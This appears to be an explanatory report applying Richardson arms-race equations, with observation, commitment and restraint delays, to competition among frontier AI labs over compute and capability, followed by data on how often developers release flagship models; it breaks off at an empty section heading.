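# Release cycles, intelligence lags and overshoot in frontier AI competition

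## Three delays in the AI race and what overshoot means

Frontier AI competition is the rivalry among the companies that build the most capable AI models, and among the states that host those companies. Each competitor decides how hard to compete, and how much computing capacity ("compute") to buy, partly based on what the others have. It usually learns this late, and any compute it orders in response takes more time to arrive.

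In a hypothetical but typical sequence, Lab A finishes training a model in January and uses it only internally. It releases the model in July, and Lab B learns for the first time how far ahead Lab A had got. Lab B signs contracts that month for a new data center, which opens two years later. By then Lab A has released several more models, and Lab B's new capacity is a response to the position Lab A held two and a half years earlier.

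The race involves three delays. The release interval is the time between one developer's successive model releases. Across the whole frontier, the interval is shorter because several developers release in turn. Between releases, A's capability keeps improving but outsiders see no change, so its progress appears to them in steps. The observation lag is the time between a change in a rival's real capability or compute and a competitor learning of it, here January to July. One source of this lag is the internal-public gap, the difference between the strongest model a developer has in house and the strongest it has released. The commitment lag is the time between committing to computing capacity and having it running, here two years. B's pipeline is the capacity it has ordered or contracted but does not yet run.

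The question is whether these delays make rivals build more compute, or push capability further, than they would with up-to-date information, and whether they then cut back. Answering this requires some account of how rivals react to each other.

### Richardson's equations

The usual starting point is Lewis Fry Richardson's model of arms races. Richardson (1881–1953), a Quaker physicist who also worked on the mathematics of weather, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) recounts how his posthumous book, *Arms and Insecurity* (1960), brought the model to a wide audience.

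Richardson's variables were levels of arms. For AI, let x be the compute that Lab A has running and y the compute that Lab B has running. Write x' for the rate at which x changes, in units per year. For two equal rivals the model is:

x' = k·y − a·x + g

y' = k·x − a·y + g

The term k·y is the lab's reaction to its rival, and the reaction coefficient k measures how much faster the lab builds for each unit its rival has. The term −a·x is restraint. The more a lab already runs, the more its power bills, debt and worn-out chips slow further growth, and the restraint coefficient a measures the strength of this effect. The constant g is a push to build that is independent of the rival. Richardson called it grievance; for a lab it might be a steady flow of paying customers.

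Smith points out that a can be interpreted in other ways, including as the speed at which a country adjusts toward a level it wants, which suits compute well. The equation for Lab A can be rearranged as x' = a·(T − x), where the target T is (k·y + g)/a. The lab's target depends on its rival, and each year the lab closes part of the gap between its current level and that target.

As an illustration, let a = 0.5, k = 0.3 and g = 10; these values are not estimates. If both labs have 20 units, each wants 32 and grows at 6 units a year. When both reach 40, each wants 44. At 50, each has what it wants and builds only replacements. If both had 80 units, their holdings would shrink toward 50. This resting level is g/(a − k), and it exists because restraint (a) is stronger than reaction (k).

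Now raise k to 0.6. At 20 units each, both labs want 44. At 80 each, both want 116. The targets recede faster than the labs approach them, so growth speeds up and never ends. Two equal rivals therefore settle when a exceeds k and run away when k exceeds a. (If the two are exactly equal, both labs grow by g every year forever.)

When the rivals differ, each has its own coefficients. Richardson used k and l for the two sides' reactions to each other, and a and b for their restraint. The race settles if a·b is greater than k·l. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, interpret this as the product of economic self-restraint outweighing the product of mutual fear. One highly reactive competitor therefore does not necessarily destabilize the race. If two labs both have restraint of 0.5, and their reaction coefficients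 are 0.8 and 0.2, the race still settles because 0.25 exceeds 0.16.

The race between equals can also be described by the lead (x minus y) and the total (x plus y). Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the lead shrinks at rate a + k. Adding them shows that the total approaches its resting level at rate a − k. In the stable example, any lead halves in about ten months, while the total takes about three and a half years to close half the gap to its resting level. In the runaway example, the lead shrinks even faster, so two labs can draw level while the total grows without limit.

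In these equations, the lead and the total each move toward equilibrium or away from it without ever reversing direction. Repeated swings require something more, such as a long enough delay.

### Overshoot, oscillation and runaway

People use "overshoot" loosely for any AI spending that looks excessive, but the word can mean four different things. The example below uses invented numbers to distinguish them.

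Investment overshoot occurs when capacity rises above the level its builders would choose once delayed information and deliveries have arrived. Suppose a lab has 30 units of capacity running, wants 50, and orders 20. A year later the order hasn't arrived, so the managers still count only 30 and order 20 more. When both orders arrive, the lab has 70. Sensible managers would count their own pending orders, but a rival's orders are much harder to see, and a lab that guesses them wrong can also build too much.

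That definition uses the builders' own later judgment as its benchmark, while economists often use the socially efficient level of investment. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models AI firms competing for a few dominant positions and puts their investment at around 1.5 times that level. The contest itself leads firms to commit too much capital relative to what society gets back from the technology. A firm could contribute to this excess without later regretting its investment, so the figure does not measure investment overshoot in the sense used here.

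Stopping overshoot means pushing capability past the point where rivals would stop if each could immediately see the other stop. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, if he would support pausing provided all his rivals did the same, and he answered, "I think so." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that exchange. In its model, two firms advance at a constant speed until each stops for good, and the leader's progress carries a risk of a disaster that ends all profits. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the frontier does not pass a certain threshold in any equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither firm gains by abandoning alone). If news of a stop arrives late, each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has stopped, and the frontier can pass the threshold. If the news is reasonably fast and payoffs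 meet a technical condition, the expected overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay.

In a simple example, two labs each gain one unit of capability a month, and each would stop at 10 if the other did. Lab A stops at 10, but Lab B doesn't find out until three months later, when it has reached 13. The delay in finding out is enough to cause this overshoot, even if neither lab has ordered a data center.

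Oscillation means repeated swings above and below a resting level. Suppose that level is 50 and the lab from the earlier example has a capacity of 70. It stops ordering machines, and its old chips are retired. When it orders again, the new machines take two years to arrive, so capacity falls to 38 before climbing to 57 and slipping to 46. These swings are shrinking, but swings can also grow, as in the sequence 55, 43, 60. A lab that reaches 70 once and eases back to 50 has overshot without oscillating.

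Runaway is growth with no resting level, as in the case above where k was 0.6, so there is nothing to overshoot or swing around. It may still be the most dangerous of the four. Richardson thought that exponential growth in arms could lead to war, though Smith notes that in principle it could also lead to bankruptcy.

Fast growth alone is not evidence of any of the first three. The stable pair of labs described earlier rests at 50 units each. If new customers raise g from 10 to 100, each lab more than doubles its compute within a year and eventually levels off at 500 units, without ever passing that new resting level. A chart of the first few years would look alarming, but it wouldn't even establish runaway, because growth toward a high resting level and growth with no resting level look alike early on.

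Richardson took the exponential growth in military spending by the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914 as support for his model. But Smith observes that spending can grow the same way without the rivals reacting to each other, if the causes are purely internal, such as a military-industrial complex, or if both countries are responding to a third. Two AI companies whose spending rises together may likewise be responding to each other or to the same customers and investors.

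So k could be small for AI companies. If it is, seeing rivals late would hardly matter for their compute, though ordering it years ahead still might if they misjudge demand. The record for weapons gives no strong reason to assume otherwise. According to Smith, most surveys of the statistical work find limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan looked like a better case from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear. This is a reason to use the equations to reason about mechanisms rather than to forecast anyone's capacity.

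### What the equations leave out

The model's biggest omission is foresight, which Richardson acknowledged when he said that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Real executives certainly consider what a rival will have in two years and whether their own buildup will provoke a response, but the model leaves this out.

Customer demand appears only as the constant g. That is tolerable for battleships, such as those Britain built before the First World War to match the next two largest navies combined, because they earn nothing. But a data center can pay for itself, and the fixed coefficient in −a·x can't represent a burden that may be light while customers are plentiful and suddenly heavy when they are not.

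The equations also assume two players, but the AI frontier has more. Smith mentions that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair of them is stable. The illustrative coefficients used above show this. With a = 0.5 and k = 0.3, two labs reach a stable level. If an identical third lab joins, each lab reacts to two rivals, and the race escalates without limit because the combined reaction of 0.6 exceeds 0.5, even though no lab has become more aggressive.

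The model also leaves out technical change. As methods improve, a unit of compute trains a better AI system each year, so the same x represents more capability later on. And if a lead in AI makes further progress cheaper, returns increase with scale, but Richardson implicitly assumed constant or decreasing returns. Smith cites Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, who argued in 1999 that military technologies with increasing returns should end the use of Richardson's approach, partly because such a race can have several resting levels instead of one.

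### Whether any model has all three delays

Several recent models fill part of this gap. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies Richardson-type equations to AI attack and defense, with a boundary between containment and runaway. These are ordinary differential equations that depend only on present values, so they leave out reaction delays.

Faria and Martynyuk add a delay to Richardson's equations in a model of countries in general. They use a single number to cover intelligence gathering, parliamentary debate and factory construction, though they acknowledge that the real delays are not all the same. The same delay also applies to a country's response to its own weapons, which fits an AI lab poorly because a lab knows what it is currently running.

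*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats the observation lag most clearly, using a different kind of model. Two firms' AI models become public only after a fixed lag, so each firm knows only how capable its rival was some time ago. Public capability rises smoothly rather than in steps at each release, and the firms can change speed at any moment without first ordering capacity.

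The closest existing work on the commitment lag is a diagram in *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026). It shows how a nation notices a shortage of chips, electricity, water or skilled workers and invests to fill it, with a different delay for each. A country strong in chips, for example, may find that it lacks the electricity to run them. Clancy and Naugle have not yet turned the diagram into a simulation. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) has working equations for the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware between two blocs, and includes cases where capital adjusts slowly. Slow adjustment differs from a commitment lag because it adds capacity gradually from the start, while a data center adds none for two years and then a great deal.

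*The Power Game* (2026), an unsigned draft about two labs that compete in discrete periods, fixes the total supply of compute, so neither lab ever has compute on order.

As of December 2026, no published model appears to combine all three delays for AI, so the answer has to be pieced together from models with conflicting assumptions. Countries in the delayed Richardson equations follow a fixed rule and never look ahead, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's game work out every consequence in advance and face no construction delays. Real labs are presumably somewhere in between, so a result that holds under both sets of assumptions deserves more trust than one that requires either extreme.

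## Which delays make a race overshoot

When two equal rivals respond late to their own costs, the delay can start growing swings in the race. A delay in seeing what the other is doing cannot do this by itself, however long it is, as long as restraint is stronger than reaction.

The example throughout uses Richardson's equations with a restraint coefficient (a) of 0.5 per year, a reaction coefficient (k) of 0.4 per year and a constant push (g) of 5 units per year. These coefficients are illustrative, as are any numbers of years calculated from them. Each lab's resting level is g/(a − k), or 50 units, so their combined resting level is 100.

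Without delays, the lead shrinks at a + k, or 0.9 per year, and halves about every nine months. The total approaches its resting level at a − k, or 0.1 per year, and takes about seven years to close half the gap. These speeds matter because a fast correction overshoots after a shorter delay than a slow one does.

### When only the view of the rival is late

Suppose each lab knows its own capacity but sees its rival's as it stood σ years ago, where σ is the observation lag:

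x'(t) = k·y(t − σ) − a·x(t) + g

y'(t) = k·x(t − σ) − a·y(t) + g

To find out whether this pair settles, consider a small departure from the resting level that changes in proportion to e^(λt). If λ is negative the departure dies away, and if λ is positive it grows. When λ is a complex number the departure swings up and down, and the real part of λ determines whether the swings shrink or grow. Putting such a departure into both equations leaves one condition on λ, the characteristic equation:

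(λ + a)² = k²·e^(−2λσ)

Taking the square root of the characteristic equation gives λ + a = k·e^(−λσ), which governs the total, and λ + a = −k·e^(−λσ), which governs the lead.

If a departure did not die away, λ would be zero or positive. The left side of the characteristic equation would then be at least a², which is 0.25 here. The right side would be at most k², or 0.16, because the exponential would be at most 1, so the two sides could not be equal. The same comparison of sizes works for complex λ, so it rules out growing swings as well as steady growth. The argument doesn't depend on σ, so no observation lag can destabilize a race in which a exceeds k.

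This is a special case of a general result in *Stability region and critical delay* (Nishiguchi, 2021) about a quantity that responds partly to its present level, with strength A, and partly to its level some time ago, with strength w. The quantity settles whatever the delay if A is positive and w is at least −A but less than A. Here A is 0.5, and w is 0.4 for the total and −0.4 for the lead.

The lag slows the total's approach to its resting level. While both labs are growing, each sees its rival as smaller than it is and builds less than it would with current information. A six-month lag lengthens the time to close half the gap from about seven years to a little over eight. If the total has always been below its resting level, it never rises above it, so late intelligence alone does not make the total overshoot in this model.

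An observation lag can make the lead overshoot slightly, so that the trailing lab moves ahead. Suppose Lab A has 55 units and Lab B has 45, and both have held those levels long enough for each to know the other's. With a lag of one year, B keeps reacting to A's 55 units for a year after A has begun to shrink. B overtakes A, leads by at most about 0.4 units, and then the gap closes. Such reversals appear once the lag passes about eight months, and they always die out.

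If k exceeds a, the same equations produce a runaway race, and the lag only slows it. With k raised to 0.6, the total's long-run growth rate is 10% a year without a lag, 7.7% with a six-month lag and 4.7% with a two-year lag. Even a very long lag doesn't bring the rate to zero, because reaction outweighs restraint even when both labs are growing very slowly. A lag of almost eight years would also make the lead swing ever more widely. Better intelligence about rivals shortens the lag, so in a runaway race it makes compute grow faster.

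This is consistent with the stopping overshoot in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* because the two models differ. A firm in that game cannot give up the capability it gained while waiting for news that its rival had stopped, whereas labs in Richardson's equations keep adjusting a level that can fall as well as rise.

### When every term is late

The delay does far more damage if it also applies to a lab's response to its own capacity. Hill (1978), in *A Time Lagged Arms Race Model*, introduced the same delay τ into both terms:

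x'(t) = k·y(t − τ) − a·x(t − τ) + g

For an AI lab, this describes managers who order machines based on what both labs have running today, without counting the machines they have already ordered. The new machines arrive τ years later, so growth today depends on what both labs had running τ years ago.

Faria and Martynyuk worked out exactly how long τ can be before the race loses its stability. With a and b as the two sides' restraint and k and l as their reaction, and provided that ab exceeds kl, the critical delay is:

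τ = π·[(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / [4(ab − kl)]

For equal rivals, the threshold delay reduces to π/(2(a + k)), or 1.75 years in the example. Disturbances die out if the delay is shorter than this and grow if it is longer. Lengthening the delay further never restores stability.

The lead becomes unstable at a much shorter delay than the total. Subtracting one lab's equation from the other's shows that the lead changes at −(a + k) times its value τ years ago. At the threshold, where swings in the lead neither grow nor shrink, the correction arrives exactly a quarter of a cycle late, so a full cycle lasts four delays, or about seven years. The correction is then strongest as the lead passes through zero, which carries the lead over to the other side. The total corrects itself much more slowly, at a rate of a − k, and stays stable until the delay reaches π/(2(a − k)), or 15.7 years.

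Two labs that react unequally can have the same critical delay as two that react equally, because the formula depends on their reaction coefficients only through the product. If both labs have restraint of 0.5 but one reacts at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, the critical delay is 1.75 years, the same as when both react at 0.4, since 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.4 × 0.4.

According to Faria and Martynyuk, Hill set the threshold three times too high. In the example, any delay under about 5.2 years would be stable by Hill's threshold. But at a delay of two years, each swing of the lead is already about a fifth larger than the previous swing in the other direction, and at five years it is more than three times as large.

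Overshoot begins at much shorter delays than instability does. The lead starts to change hands once τ exceeds 1/(e·(a + k)), where e is about 2.718, which gives 0.41 years, or roughly five months. If every term is one year late and the labs start as before, with Lab A at 55 units and Lab B at 45, B climbs to 52 while A falls to 48, so A's lead of 10 units becomes a deficit of 4. A then regains a lead of about 1.5 units, which continues to fade. When only each lab's view of its rival was a year late, the reversal was just 0.4 units. Most of the difference arises because labs keep correcting a gap after the machines to close it are already on the way.

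Faria and Martynyuk also use the 1/e condition in a theorem on races whose coefficients change over time. They interpret it as a warning that a race "risks getting out of control" when response strength times delay exceeds about 0.37. This warning is too pessimistic for two equal rivals with constant coefficients. With delays between 0.41 and 1.75 years, the lead swings, but according to their own exact result, the swings die out.

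Beyond the critical delay, the outcome depends on how the labs respond to large gaps. In linear equations the swings grow forever, which is impossible in a real race. Faria and Martynyuk therefore added nonlinear terms, assuming for simplicity that these begin at the third power, and found two possibilities. In the "soft" case, when the delay is just above the critical value, the swings settle into a cycle of constant size. In the "hard" case, a large enough shock can set off escalating swings even when the delay is slightly below the critical value. They expect the soft case if hostility levels off as arsenals become huge, and the hard case if it accelerates. Limits on chip supply would probably push AI toward the soft case, because a lab that falls twice as far behind cannot build twice as fast.

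Their broadest conclusion is that past a certain reaction time peace is impossible, even if both sides want it. For AI labs, this depends on the questionable assumption that labs ignore their own pipelines. If each lab instead counts what it has ordered as if it were already running, and reacts to its rival's capacity once that is running and visible, the model can be written in terms of committed capacity, meaning capacity running plus capacity on order. A lab knows its own commitments at once and learns of its rival's after the commitment lag plus the observation lag. This gives the same equation as when only the view of the rival is late, but with a longer σ, and it is stable at every lag when a exceeds k.

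A stable race can still overshoot. If data centers take two years to open and news of them takes another six months, one lab's 10-unit lead in committed capacity turns into a 3.7-unit lead for its rival, then a 1.2-unit lead for the first lab. Counting its own orders keeps a lab from making the swings grow, but the first overshoot still happens because neither lab can see the orders its rival has placed.

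### When restraint is late

Some of the pressure that holds a lab back arrives late even if its managers count every order. Power bills and depreciation begin only once a data center is running, whereas a rival may react to the announcement. To represent this, let x and y again stand for committed capacity. Each lab sees the other's commitments at once, but feels the burden of its own c years after making them:

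x'(t) = k·y(t) − a·x(t − c) + g

Adding the two labs' equations shows that the total pushes itself up immediately, at rate k, and holds itself back late, at rate a. The lead behaves differently. A lab that is behind reacts to its rival immediately, which shrinks the gap without waiting for any bills. So the total now becomes unstable first, at a delay of:

c = arccos(k/a) / √(a² − k²)

With the example's coefficients, arccos(0.8) is about 0.64 and the square root is 0.3, which gives a delay of 2.1 years. The corresponding delay for the lead is 8.3 years. Damped overshoot of the total begins at a delay of about 1.2 years.

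The overshoot can be large even well inside the stable range. Suppose both labs have held steady at 20 committed units for some time before the start, and restraint lags by two years. They pass their resting level of 50 in less than five years and peak at about 72 each between nine and ten years after the start. With immediate restraint, they would have reached only 38 by then. After the peak, they fall to about 34 over the next decade, then rise again, with each swing a little over 70% of the size of the last.

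At the threshold, a full cycle of these swings takes about 21 years, compared with seven for the lead when every term is delayed. A lab's costs, customers and technology are unlikely to keep the same coefficients for two decades, so the useful part of the result for AI is the first rise above the resting level. The later cycles are mostly of mathematical interest.

Surprisingly, an observation lag can make the total slightly more stable. With a lag of six months, the total stays stable until restraint is about 2.6 years late, up from 2.1 without the lag. (No simple formula covers two different lags, so the 2.6 figure comes from solving the characteristic equation numerically.) During the boom, each lab reacts to an older, smaller version of its rival, which slows the climb.

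It has the opposite effect on the lead, whose threshold falls from 8.3 years to 6.4. A longer observation lag moves both thresholds further in the same directions. If restraint is two years late, the lead's swings start to grow once each lab also sees its rival with a lag of more than about a year and a half. A long enough observation lag brings back the instability that appears when every term is late.

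The table gives the delay, in years, at which each kind of behavior begins. All values use the illustrative coefficients a = 0.5 and k = 0.4.

| What arrives late | Total overshoots from | Total's swings grow from | Lead overshoots from | Lead's swings grow from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of the rival | never | never | 0.7 | never |
| Every term | 3.7 | 15.7 | 0.4 | 1.75 |
| Restraint | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 8.3 |
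| Restraint, with the view of the rival six months late | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 6.4 |

In the last row, the figures are for the delay in restraint.

Late restraint is the main danger in the columns on total compute, which matter most to anyone worried about how much the world builds. A government worried about falling behind would look at the lead, which changes hands most easily when labs base new orders on the compute they have running and don't count what they have already ordered.

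### How much depends on unmeasured coefficients

Every threshold depends on a and k, which nobody has measured for AI labs. Nishiguchi shows that the critical delay scales inversely with the coefficients, so doubling both halves it. When only restraint is late, the total's threshold lies between 1/a and π/(2a) for any k below a. That range is 1.0 to 1.6 years for a = 1, 2.0 to 3.1 years for a = 0.5, and 10 to 16 years for a = 0.1, which is longer than any plausible construction delay.

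So strong restraint does not always prevent overshoot. If high costs take effect late, a lab builds freely for years and then cuts back sharply. Lower costs with the same delay would allow more compute in the end but cause smaller swings along the way.

The restraint coefficient can stand for the burden of costs or, as Smith points out, for the speed of adjustment toward a target. The choice makes no difference to the equation without delays, but with delays it determines which row of the table applies. A lab adjusting toward a target knows how much capacity it already has and can correct at once, which points to the first row. A lab held back by power bills and debt bears them only after the capacity arrives, which points to the rows with late restraint. Real labs probably have both kinds of restraint.

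The reaction coefficient is just as ambiguous. Richardson considered a version in which each side responds to the gap between its own level and its rival's, instead of to the rival's absolute level. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, gives the equation as x' = K·(y − x) − α·x + g, where K measures the response to the gap and α the burden of arms. This is the original model with K in place of k and K + α in place of a, so restraint always exceeds reaction, and a race without delays always settles. Richardson rejected this version as inadequate for that reason, since arms races do occur.

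A model in which each side responds to the gap between them may suit AI labs better than it suited European armies, because a lab that has fallen behind wants to catch up and a lab far in front can relax. The example can be read this way, with K = 0.4 and α = 0.1. Such a race cannot escalate without limit, but the lead becomes more sensitive to delay as labs respond more strongly to the gap. Raising K to an illustrative value of 1 would cut the critical delay, with every term delayed, from 1.75 years to about nine months.

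Richardson's estimate shows how hard it would be to settle these questions with data. He added up the defense budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which grew from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted the yearly increase in this total against its level, he got four points close to a line with a slope of about 0.73 per year. On his assumptions, the slope equals k − a, so its positive value means that reaction exceeded restraint and the race was a runaway.

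But the two sides' combined spending shows only the difference between the reaction and restraint coefficients. A reaction of 0.8 with restraint of 0.07 gives the same slope as a reaction of 2 with restraint of 1.27. The lead's critical delay depends on the sum of the coefficients, and a history of combined spending contains no information about that sum.

Four data points are also very few. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, calculated that with six observations and four explanatory variables, a regression must explain more than 99% of the variation to be statistically significant at the 5% level. He also regarded the pre-war data as evidence against Richardson's model, despite the famous fit. A colleague had suggested that standard estimates would make unstable races look stable. Rattinger found that the literature contradicted this for long data series, but he knew of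 no analysis for short ones. AI competition has a short history and its participants keep changing, so models of it would also have few observations to fit.

The limited evidence on AI suggests that k is above zero but doesn't show how large it is. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes the capital spending of large cloud companies as partly defensive, because a company that doesn't invest may lose corporate customers and partnerships with AI developers. This reaction to rivals could be a minor influence compared with growth in demand, or it could be the main reason for the last few hundred billion dollars of spending.

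The industry's growth doesn't determine k either. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reported in October that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI put the 2023 rate at about sixfold a year. If rivalry alone produced the recent growth, k would have to exceed a by about 0.9 per year, a larger gap than in Richardson's pre-war estimate. Rising demand and better chips could produce the same growth even if k were close to zero.

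The thresholds describe behavior around a resting level, and compute does not seem to be anywhere near one. Some models of AI development have no resting level. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies how countries could verify restraint in AI, assumes that installed compute doubles every six months. If the industry is in a runaway, late restraint would speed up growth instead of causing overshoot.

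### What a more realistic model would change

Apart from release steps and foresight, three simplifications in the model would matter even if the coefficients were known. Each can be checked with a small change to the model.

One assumption is that every response arrives after exactly the same delay. Rattinger pointed out that defense programs stretch over several years, and suggested giving less weight to a rival's older arms levels. If all the responses in the example are spread out this way, the lead can still overshoot, but its swings don't grow, whatever the average delay. The growing swings in Hill's model require each response to arrive all at once.

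The effect of late restraint depends less on whether the delay is fixed or spread out. If the burden builds up gradually, with the same fading weights, the total's swings still grow once the average delay exceeds 1/k, or 2.5 years, compared with 2.1 years for a fixed delay. This is a good reason to take an overshoot in total compute more seriously than a lead that changes hands in ever wider swings, because a large lab's deliveries are spread out. Each data center arrives in a block, but the lab opens many sites at different times.

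The second simplification is that capacity falls as easily as it rises. A lab can stop placing orders, but it still has the data centers it has already built, and it may have signed leases that outlast the chips inside. Capacity then shrinks only as fast as equipment retires. Suppose both labs have reached the peak of 72 units and want to return to 50. The descent takes a little under two years if 20% of capacity retires each year, and about seven if only 5% does. The dip below the resting level may be shallower in the slower case because the labs have time to notice that they are approaching it.

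The third is that a lab responds to a rival's cuts as strongly as to its growth. Rattinger proposed an alternative for the Cold War, in which each side answers increases but ignores decreases, and so keeps reacting to the highest level its opponent ever reached. If two labs behaved this way after both peaking at 72, each lab's target, (k·y + g)/a, would be about 68, because y would stay fixed at 72. The labs would settle there instead of at 50, and most of the overshoot would become permanent.

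## Release cycles: competing in steps

The equations so far treat progress as continuous, but rivals and customers see it in steps, so both tend to respond on only a few days each year. If those days were far enough apart, two labs could keep overtaking each other even with no other delay.

### How often developers release

Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship releases by seven developers between March 14, 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and July 16, 2026. Segreto included text and reasoning models, excluded image and video models, and counted same-day launches by one developer as a single release. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in 2026.

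Segreto attributes the very short combined gap largely to the number of developers, since seven labs that each release every month or two produce a steady stream. That explains why the gap is short but not why it has shrunk since 2024. From 2024 to 2026 the combined gap shrank by a factor of 3.6, while Anthropic's own release interval shrank by a factor of 4. Segreto's count also seems to omit at least one model, Meta's Muse Spark. Segreto writes that Meta had released no frontier language model since April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark in April 2026.

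A second count covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), in *A New Flagship Every Six Days on Average* (2026), relayed a chart in which the two companies' combined interval between releases fell from 73 days in 2023 to 18 in 2026. The outlet itself counted eight flagships from Anthropic and six from OpenAI in the 265 days to September 22, 2026, or one every 19 days. The 2023 figure rests on very few events, since a 73-day interval implies only five releases in a year.

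| Average days between flagship releases | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven developers combined (Segreto) | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| OpenAI alone (Segreto) | – | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| Anthropic alone (Segreto) | – | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic combined (Xinzhiyuan) | 73 | – | – | 18–19 |

The release count depends on what qualifies as a "flagship". Leaving out coding variants and cheaper versions of an existing model reduces the 14 releases of 2026 to about 11, or one every 24 days. The trend still holds, but a difference of a few days between two such averages is not meaningful.

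The first week of September 2026 was especially crowded. IT之家 (ITHome) reported in *Tech Giants Update AI Models in Quick Succession* (2026), citing CNBC, that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta and Google released Muse Spark 1.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. 钛媒体 (TMTPost) reported in *Models Go Out of Date on Release Day* (2026) that Meta's model passed Google's within five hours on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Both ranked below Fable 5.1, which led with 66 points, against 62 for the strongest version of Meta's model and 59 for Google's.

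The lead passes from one company to another less often than the number of releases suggests. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for 352 days. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, stayed in first place for a median of about seven weeks. Tunguz (2026), an investor, puts the average time in first place at 41 days. But many of these changes were from one OpenAI model to the next. On Epoch AI's index, an OpenAI model led from August 2025 to June 2026, except for 23 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's lead also depends on tiny margins. In June, its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

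On October 28, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, when only selected users had access to it. By November 17, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, so Google's lead lasted 20 days at most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, put OpenAI three points behind Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index and level with it on Epoch AI's.

### When steps make rivals leapfrog

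Let L be Lab A's lead over Lab B in capability, and T the release interval in years. Suppose both labs release on the same day. Each then plans its next model from what the two releases showed, and changes nothing until the next release. Without steps, the lead shrinks at a rate of (a + k)·L, where a and k are the restraint and reaction coefficients from the delayed equations. With steps, that rate stays fixed for the whole interval, so at the next release the lead is:

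L_next = L·[1 − (a + k)·T]

When (a + k)·T is below 1, the lead shrinks without changing hands. At 0.5, Lab A's lead of 10 points becomes 5 and then 2.5. Between 1 and 2, each correction overshoots, so the lead changes hands, but the gap still shrinks. At 1.5, a lead of 10 becomes a deficit of 5 and then a lead of 2.5. Above 2, the lead changes hands and the gap grows. At 2.5, a lead of 10 becomes a deficit of 15 and then a lead of 22.5.

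With the illustrative value used earlier, a + k = 0.9 per year, the multiplier is 0.82 when releases are 73 days apart and 0.95 when they are 19 days apart. After a year, a 10-point lead shrinks to 3.7 points with the longer interval and 4.0 with the shorter one, so the release schedule makes almost no difference. Leapfrogging would require releases more than 13 months apart, and the leapfrogs would grow only if releases were more than 26 months apart.

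A much stronger response changes the result. If a + k is 18 per year (also illustrative), the multiplier is −2.6 with releases every 73 days, so a lead becomes a deficit 2.6 times as large at the next release. With releases every 19 days, the multiplier is about 0.06, and the lead almost vanishes. More frequent releases stabilize this race because neither lab acts for long on an outdated comparison.

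Labs probably don't respond so strongly. A lab adjusting continuously at a rate of 18 per year would close 95% of a gap in two months. It could perhaps do that by releasing a model it had already trained, but building a better one usually takes longer.

The combined interval may also be too short, because a lab that corrects its course only at its own releases does so about half as often, or roughly every 38 days in 2026. At that interval, the strong response gives a multiplier of −0.87, so the labs still leapfrog each other, but by slowly shrinking amounts. The weaker response gives smooth convergence at either interval.

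The formula also assumes that a lab ignores its own progress between releases, the same questionable assumption that made every term late in Hill's model. If each lab instead tracks its own capability daily, and only its information about the rival stays fixed between releases, the multiplier becomes (1 + k/a)·e^(−aT) − k/a. This can never fall below −k/a, so leapfrogs cannot grow while restraint exceeds reaction, however rarely the labs release. With a = 10 and k = 8, which sum to the same 18 per year, the multiplier with 73 days between releases is −0.56 instead of −2.6.

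The analysis so far holds the response per year fixed, as if a lab's correction depended on the researcher hours and compute it can apply over time. A lab might instead correct a fixed percentage of the gap with each release. If it aims to correct 150% each time, the multiplier is −0.5 however long the interval between releases, so shorter cycles make the swings faster but not smaller. A lead of 10 falls below 1 after four releases, which takes 292 days at the 2023 pace and 76 days at the 2026 pace.

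The total could matter more in that second case. Imagine two labs that take turns, each releasing a model 3 points better than the rival's latest. The lead changes hands with each release but stays at 3 points, while the frontier rises 3 points per release. Five releases a year would raise it by 15 points and 19 releases by 57. A stock of unreleased models would let a lab keep this up for a while, but in the long run its research would have to improve at the same speed.

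In the original step model, by contrast, the interval between releases, T, barely affects the total. Each release multiplies the total's distance from its resting level by 1 − (a − k)·T. With a − k = 0.1, the total would overshoot only if releases were more than ten years apart, so release steps are a poor explanation for investment overshoot.

### Whether developers react to each other

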